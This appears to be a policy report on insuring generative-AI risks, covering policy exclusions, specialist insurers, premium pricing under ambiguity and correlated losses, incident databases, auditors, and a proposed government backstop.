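American insurers now have standard wording to exclude risks from generative AI, which produces text, images or code. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes policy forms for much of the industry, introduced three optional exclusions that took effect in January 2026. They apply to general liability insurance, which pays when a business injures somebody or damages their property. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), one form excludes injuries,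 property damage and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. Another excludes only personal and advertising injury, and the third excludes injuries and damage from a company's products or finished work.

The insurer W.R. Berkley wrote a much broader exclusion for policies that protect directors and professional advisers. It applies to any claim that involves "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A defendant could therefore lose its cover if the plaintiff's lawyer mentions AI in the complaint, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS.

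CSIS counts more than 60 insurance groups that filed to use AI exclusions in 2026. It also cites an April report in The Information that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of requests. But an approved exclusion may never appear in a policy. AIG obtained the option to use one but says it has no plans to do so. Joe Lam of Verisk, ISO's parent company, helped write the exclusion forms and told Insurance Journal in July that he didn't know how many insurers had adopted them. The filings are good evidence that insurers want the option to exclude AI, but much weaker evidence that businesses have already lost coverage. More exclusions are likely, since Verisk confirmed in July that it was drafting some for AI agents.

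CSIS also reproduces a table of 14 AI harms and eight types of policy, which marks about 80 percent of the combinations as excluded. This exaggerates insurers' retreat from covering AI, because many of the exclusions are to be expected, such as patent infringement under an employment policy. The table is also adapted from a 2023 document by the broker Aon, so it can't show what insurers did in 2026.

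The specialist market is small but growing. Armilla, which sells policies on behalf of insurers at Lloyd's of London, offers up to $25 million per customer for AI errors and regulatory violations. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million for losses from AI agents. Since 2018 Munich Re has sold a policy that pays when a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level, so the insurer can test the model in advance instead of waiting for a history of claims. AXA XL added generative AI to its cyber policies in 2024, but only for companies that develop or run their own models, which excludes the many businesses that subscribe to a chatbot.

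Leading AI developers need much more cover than these limits allow. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for AI risks. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case.

### How a specialist sets a price

Trout and colleagues propose a formula that an insurer can use before it has many claims. The lead author works for AIUC, which would benefit from a larger market, but the method is similar to pricing in other kinds of insurance:

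premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) / (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the cost of a typical claim, probability is the chance that one task causes a claim, and exposure is the number of tasks. The next three terms adjust the price for the system's safeguards, the customer's industry and the risk that many customers will have losses at once.

Suppose a bank's AI agent handles a million requests a year. Tests suggest that one request in 100,000 leads to a claim, and similar mistakes by human staff cost about $5,000 each. The expected loss is ten claims a year, or $50,000. The insurer takes off 20 percent for good safeguards, then adds 50 percent because banking mistakes can bring in regulators, then adds 20 percent for shared failures. That makes $72,000, and a 10 percent profit margin brings the premium to $80,000.

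The insurer can get all of these inputs without the government. It can test the agent, look up what similar human mistakes have cost, and ask the developer how much the bank uses the model. The test result is the least reliable of the main inputs, because customers ask things that testers didn't think of. If the true rate is one claim in 20,000 requests, the expected loss is $250,000 and the premium is far too low.

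The accumulation factor is even harder to estimate. Insurers currently avoid much of the problem by keeping limits low and excluding large failures at the company that supplies the model. But an insurer can't enforce that exclusion without logs showing whether the supplier's model or the customer's settings caused the loss.

### Which tests of insurability does AI fail?

In 1982 the actuary Baruch Berliner set out nine criteria for deciding whether private insurers can cover a risk. In October 2025 the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's international think tank, applied them to generative AI.

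| Criterion | What insurers want | Problem with generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses that happen by chance | Hard to assess unless somebody validates the system |
| Maximum possible loss | An amount the insurer can survive | One failure can disrupt many services |
| Average loss | A moderate amount | Fines and damaged reputations can be expensive |
| Loss frequency | Enough losses to estimate a rate | Little data so far |
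| Information asymmetry | Customers who know little that the insurer doesn't | Insurers can't easily see how customers run AI |
| Premium | Enough for the insurer, affordable for the customer | Uncertainty raises the price |
| Coverage limit | High enough to be useful | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy | Cover that society accepts | Some AI content is harmful or biased |
| Legality | Cover that the law permits | Copyright, liability and AI law are changing |

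The Geneva Association's own summary lists three criteria that AI risk fails: maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry. It expects AI losses to become frequent enough to measure in the medium term. CSIS summarises these results inconsistently. In one place it lists loss frequency as a failure instead of average loss, and says the remaining six criteria are in doubt. Elsewhere it lists the same three failures as the Geneva Association, but says five of the remaining criteria are under strain and one has minimal problems.

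The correction matters for policy because an incident database is best at measuring frequency, which the Geneva Association doesn't count among the outright failures. The database can also help estimate average loss if it records costs. It helps much less with the largest possible loss or with customers who hide how they use AI.

The Geneva Association calls its ratings subjective, and the one for average loss is the most debatable. As evidence of how widely losses vary, CSIS lists a refund of 812 Canadian dollars for an Air Canada chatbot's false promise, $25 million that the engineering firm Arup lost to deepfake fraud, $110 million that a plaintiff demanded from Google for defamation, and Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of a dispute over training data. But an insurer would normally cover these under different policies, each with a narrower range of losses.

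AI harms also differ in how well they meet Berliner's criteria. In a white paper, the privacy consultancy Privcore sorts generative AI harms into four categories by the number, size and correlation of claims. It expects insurers to cover two of the categories and charge more for another. Only the category with many large, highly correlated claims may be uninsurable.

### The price of an uncertain probability

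Suppose an insurer sells a policy that pays $10 million if a company's AI agent causes a major loss. The insurer has three estimates of the annual probability, 0.5, 1 and 4 percent, and considers them equally likely. Their average is about 1.83 percent, so the expected loss is about $183,000 a year.

A cautious insurer charges extra for this ambiguity about the probability. One simple way is to give half the weight to the worst estimate and half to the average:

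0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 1.83% ≈ 2.92%

The insurer then charges about $292,000 before expenses. The extra $108,000 is the price of ambiguity.

Experiments show that insurance professionals charge more for ambiguous risks. In *Ambiguity Aversion in the Field of Insurance* (Cabantous 2007), 78 French actuaries priced hypothetical risks. They set higher premiums when experts agreed only on a range of probabilities than when the probability was precise, and the highest premiums when experts disagreed. American insurers also charged more for ambiguous risks in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?* (Cabantous et al. 2011). They charged more for disagreement than for an agreed range when they priced floods and hurricanes, but less when they priced house fires. These prices were hypothetical, and competition might force insurers to accept less in a real market. But experts disagree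 about AI more than about most risks, so ambiguity probably raises the price of AI insurance substantially.

If a published test settled which of the three probabilities was right, the insurer would no longer need the extra charge.

| Information published | Premium before expenses |
|---|---|
| None | $292,000 |
| The probability is 0.5% | $50,000 |
| The probability is 1% | $100,000 |
| The probability is 4% | $400,000 |

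Publication lowers the average price by $108,000, to $183,000. But there is a one-in-three chance that the published results are bad and the price rises to $400,000, which may make some AI systems too expensive to use.

A government test of what a model can do wouldn't give insurers everything they need to price AI risk, because it wouldn't measure how often somebody will use the model to attack a customer.

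### A hundred policies and one shared model

Now suppose the insurer knows that the probability is exactly 1 percent and sells 100 of these policies. It expects to pay $10 million a year in total. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation, a measure of how much the total varies from year to year, is

$10 million × √(100 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ $10 million

If all 100 customers use the same model and a fault makes them fail together, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The expected loss is still $10 million a year, but the standard deviation is now about $100 million.

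The price difference is larger than these figures suggest because insurers also need enough capital to survive a one-in-200-year loss. With independent losses, a year that bad brings four claims, so the insurer needs $30 million on top of the $10 million it expects to pay. With one shared fault, it needs an extra $990 million. If investors want a 10 percent return, capital adds $30,000 to each policy in the independent case and $990,000 in the shared one. Before other expenses, the premium for $10 million of cover is $130,000 in the independent case and $1.09 million in the shared one, which few businesses would pay.

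Actual AI systems fall between these extremes. Three companies supply the models for more than 80 percent of business deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. But each company sells several models that fail in different ways, and many developers keep a second supplier ready in case the first goes down. Aon's Kevin Kalinich told the Financial Times that insurers can't afford a mistake by one AI provider that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses".

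In the hypothetical case, the insurer already knows the probability, so publishing it would not lower the price. The insurer would benefit more from knowing which customers share a model, because it could then spread its policies across model suppliers. Trout and colleagues say nobody systematically tracks this.

### Would government data bring prices down?

Governments can publish only the information they have. Much of what insurers need belongs to companies, and some of it doesn't exist yet.

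| Who has it | Information | Main use in insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Classified tests of models without safeguards; confidential incident reports | Cyber and catastrophe cover |
| Companies | Logs, near misses, safeguards, amount of AI use, past claims | Pricing an individual customer |
| Nobody | A long record of losses from current AI agents | Estimating how often they cause claims |

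The record of AI losses is short partly because the technology is new. *Human Error, Not AI Agents, Is Driving Cyber Losses* (Risk & Insurance, 2026) reports on claims at the cyber insurer Resilience from January 2024 to June 2026. AI agents had carried out attacks elsewhere but hadn't yet caused any claims at Resilience. No government could have published a loss history that would have helped Resilience price such attacks.

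Missing loss data, unsettled law and correlated losses can explain the exclusions without official secrecy. ISO introduced its forms in 2025, and the Financial Times reported on Berkley's exclusion that November, seven months before officials told the American testing centre to stop publishing its reviews. The June instruction therefore can't have started the trend, though earlier secrecy might have contributed, since the centre had already kept most American results private.

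Most AI lawsuits also have little to do with what the centre tests. A classified hacking score would not help an insurer predict whether a court will hold a company liable for copyright infringement, for example. A Gallagher study cited by Insurance Journal found that AI lawsuits increased by 978 percent from 2021 to 2025. Patent cases made up 11.9 percent of them, copyright cases 11.2 percent, and cases about privacy and similar personal rights 10.2 percent.

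Courts have yet to decide much of the law on who is liable when an AI agent causes harm. AI agents are not legal persons, a point the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* treats as settled, so a person or company has to answer for what an agent does. But it is often unclear whether the developer, the business that used the agent or both should be liable. One ruling could make thousands of insured businesses liable at once, which adds another source of correlated losses.

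British insurers have similar problems even though Britain's AI Security Institute publishes much more. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the Lloyd's market in 2025 and found that insurers were "remote to insureds' use of AI" and collected little data about it. If governments published more tests, insurers would not learn from them which customers let an AI agent approve payments.

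Official estimates can also be wrong. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) reports that nuclear insurers in the 1970s expected about one serious incident in 400 reactor-years, while a government report estimated one in 20,000. The insurers' figure turned out to be roughly right, so an insurer that relied on the government's estimate would have underestimated the frequency by a factor of about fifty.

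Secrecy is a better explanation for high prices or missing cover where the government knows something that private testers can't find out. The clearest candidate is hacking by the most advanced models. In a June 2026 analysis, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded that insurers can't properly judge models such as Anthropic's Mythos, because access is restricted and public tests have become too easy, and said insurers must "price uncertainty rather than risk". Anthropic imposed the original restriction, not the government, but the government could reduce the problem by publishing a coarse grade for such models. Cyber insurers might then be more willing to raise their limits, or they might add exclusions sooner. Nobody has measured either effect.

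Governments could also produce useful new data. Each state's insurance regulator holds the exclusion requests for its own state, but nobody has combined them into a national picture of which AI losses businesses can insure. CSIS proposes that the regulators do this together. It would be cheap, and the security arguments for classifying model tests wouldn't apply. Divided responsibility among 50 states explains this lack of measurement better than a wish to hide the result.

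Insurers can also expand cover without better data if someone else takes the risk. In March 2026, four Chinese government agencies issued guidelines that call for more insurance for AI and other priority technologies, backed by national reserves. The state-controlled insurer PICC already sells cover for copyright and reputation claims over AI-generated content. China's technology insurance premiums reportedly grew about 44 percent in 2025, but that figure includes other technologies and predates the guidelines. A government can make cover available by accepting losses that private insurers refuse, but this doesn't help anyone estimate how large those losses will be.

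### A shared record of incidents

CSIS's main proposal for better data is an AI incident database at NIST, the agency that houses the testing centre. Companies could report routine failures voluntarily and anonymously, with some legal protection, much as pilots report near misses. Congress would require reports of severe incidents in health care and critical infrastructure, and could protect those reports from lawsuits and public records requests.

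The voluntary track could start without a new law. Most AI failures are also safer to discuss than software flaws, because a criminal learns little from a report that, for example, a chatbot invented a medical billing code. But a company has little to gain from reporting a near miss that nobody else noticed. Trout and colleagues doubt that voluntary schemes will uncover the most damaging near misses, and they cite evidence that insurers have sometimes helped customers hide such information to avoid lawsuits.

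Protecting reports of severe incidents from public records requests could also recreate the problem with the state laws, which give officials the details and insurers only totals. To be useful for pricing, the database would need to publish each incident's cost, at least as a range, and the type of system involved.

It would also need to record how much people use AI, because a count of incidents can't show whether systems are becoming safer. Trout and colleagues estimate that incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while use grew about 4.5 times a year. After two years, the number of incidents per unit of use had therefore changed by a factor of

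(2 / 4.5)² ≈ 0.20

which is a fall of about 80 percent. Someone who saw only the incident count would have concluded that the danger had quadrupled. The underlying data are noisy and mix very different harms, so this is weak evidence that AI became safer, but it shows why an insurer needs both numbers. The same report warns that the worst incidents seem to be getting more expensive, which could offset a lower rate.

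Even with a good database, insurers would have to test current systems. Claims can take a year or more to settle, and by then the customer may be using a model with different faults.

### Can insurers make AI safer?

Customers know more about their AI than insurers do, and independent audits address this problem. AIUC insures an agent only if the agent meets the company's own standard, AIUC-1, which Fortune (2025) describes as a combination of existing frameworks and auditable rules for agents. The system has to pass new tests every quarter, which gives the insurer recent information about the system it covers. But AIUC both writes the standard and sells the insurance, so outsiders need evidence that certified systems cause fewer losses.

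Some states want to license the auditors. In June 2026 Connecticut passed a law that allows up to five independent verification organisations in a pilot that starts in July 2027. Courts would give their findings some weight as evidence. A bill in Ohio goes further and would have courts presume that a verified company isn't liable for the kinds of harm the auditor checked. That could lower premiums without making the AI safer, because victims would find it harder to win compensation. CSIS supports licensing auditors, but Fathom, the non-profit that developed the idea, sponsored the CSIS research.

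Trout, who finished the underlying research before joining AIUC, argues that insurers can act as private regulators. They profit when customers have fewer accidents, so they have reason to inspect systems, reward safeguards with lower premiums and pay for safety research that no single company would fund. The best historical example is anaesthesia. In the 1980s, after malpractice premiums had risen sharply, insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists began pooling their claims data and using it to write safety practices. Anaesthetists who followed the practices got discounts of 15 to 25 percent, and deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. Doctors and better equipment deserve much of the credit, but doctors learned from the claims data where patients were being harmed.

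Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor, and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, doubt that AI insurers will do the same. According to CSIS's summary of their 2025 study, cyber insurers competed on price and generous cover instead of security, enforced their requirements inconsistently, and routinely reimbursed ransoms, which helped to finance the criminals. An insurer that demands a strict audit may lose the customer to one that asks a few questions. Trout accepts part of this and adds that some cyber insurers hired lawyers who kept investigators' findings from the customer so that they couldn't become evidence of negligence.

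Trout and colleagues respond by citing a survey of German businesses, in which cyber losses at insured firms rose about 70 percent over four years, compared with 250 percent across the economy. The difference is encouraging, but insurance may not have caused it. More careful firms may have been more likely to buy insurance, and insurers may have turned careless ones away.

Trout's argument is most convincing where one insurer would pay for a large share of the damage and can check what customers do. It is weaker for an ordinary business that buys $5 million of cover from the cheapest insurer. Both sides want the government to make companies disclose incidents. Schwarcz and Wolff want regulators to collect standardised data instead of waiting for insurers to do it, and Trout thinks only the law can stop companies from hiding what went wrong.

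The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI would prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted". Existing policies already pay some AI claims, and Abraham and Sharkey expect a separate market to develop, as one did for cyber insurance. The growth of specialist cover supports their view for ordinary losses, but a market with $50 million limits has not yet proved able to handle a catastrophe.

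### If the government has to pay

For the largest losses, CSIS proposes a government backstop that Congress would prepare now and phase in as loss data become available. It would be layered like nuclear insurance. Private insurers would pay roughly the first $500 million, the AI industry would jointly pay the next tens of billions, and the government would pay for losses above that. If the industry layer were $20 billion, a $40 billion disaster would cost the government $19.5 billion.

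A government backstop, like an insurance policy, has an expected cost even in years without a claim, although CSIS says a backstop that is never used would cost nothing. If a $40 billion disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, the expected cost of the government's share is $195 million a year. The backstop can also make companies less careful, and Trout and colleagues cite evidence that the terrorism program has had this effect.

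If a government had to pay for AI losses under a backstop, it would need an estimate of the risk to decide what to charge and which safeguards to demand. It has a reason to measure the risk even without such a law, since it would probably have to help after a disaster, but a backstop would put a specific amount of public money at stake. The Treasury's yearly data call to terrorism insurers shows that a backstop can produce estimates of damage, though not of probability.

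The government would also gain a reason to understate the risk. Suppose officials estimated the annual chance of the disaster at 0.1 percent when it was really 1 percent. The fair charge for the government's layer would appear to be $19.5 million instead of $195 million. AI companies would save about $175 million a year, and the commitment would look cheap to Congress. The officials would probably have left office before anybody could prove them wrong, since even at 1 percent a year, the chance of going 68 years without a disaster is slightly better than even.

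The record of existing programs suggests that having to pay claims is not enough to make a government price risk accurately. The federal flood program paid claims for decades while it charged many owners of risky houses too little. Floods happen every year, and the program's losses eventually helped make its prices more accurate. An AI backstop might go decades without a claim, so its losses would correct a false estimate much more slowly.

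Congress could reduce the temptation by giving the estimate to an office that doesn't promote AI and by collecting the charge in advance, so that a low estimate leaves a visible shortfall in the fund. It could also require the government to sell a small part of its risk to investors through catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if the disaster happens. Trout and colleagues caution that investors would know much less than the AI companies. Investors would also charge extra for ambiguity, so the price would somewhat overstate the expected loss. But if they demanded ten times the official charge, the government would have to explain the difference, and its classified test results would be the obvious evidence.
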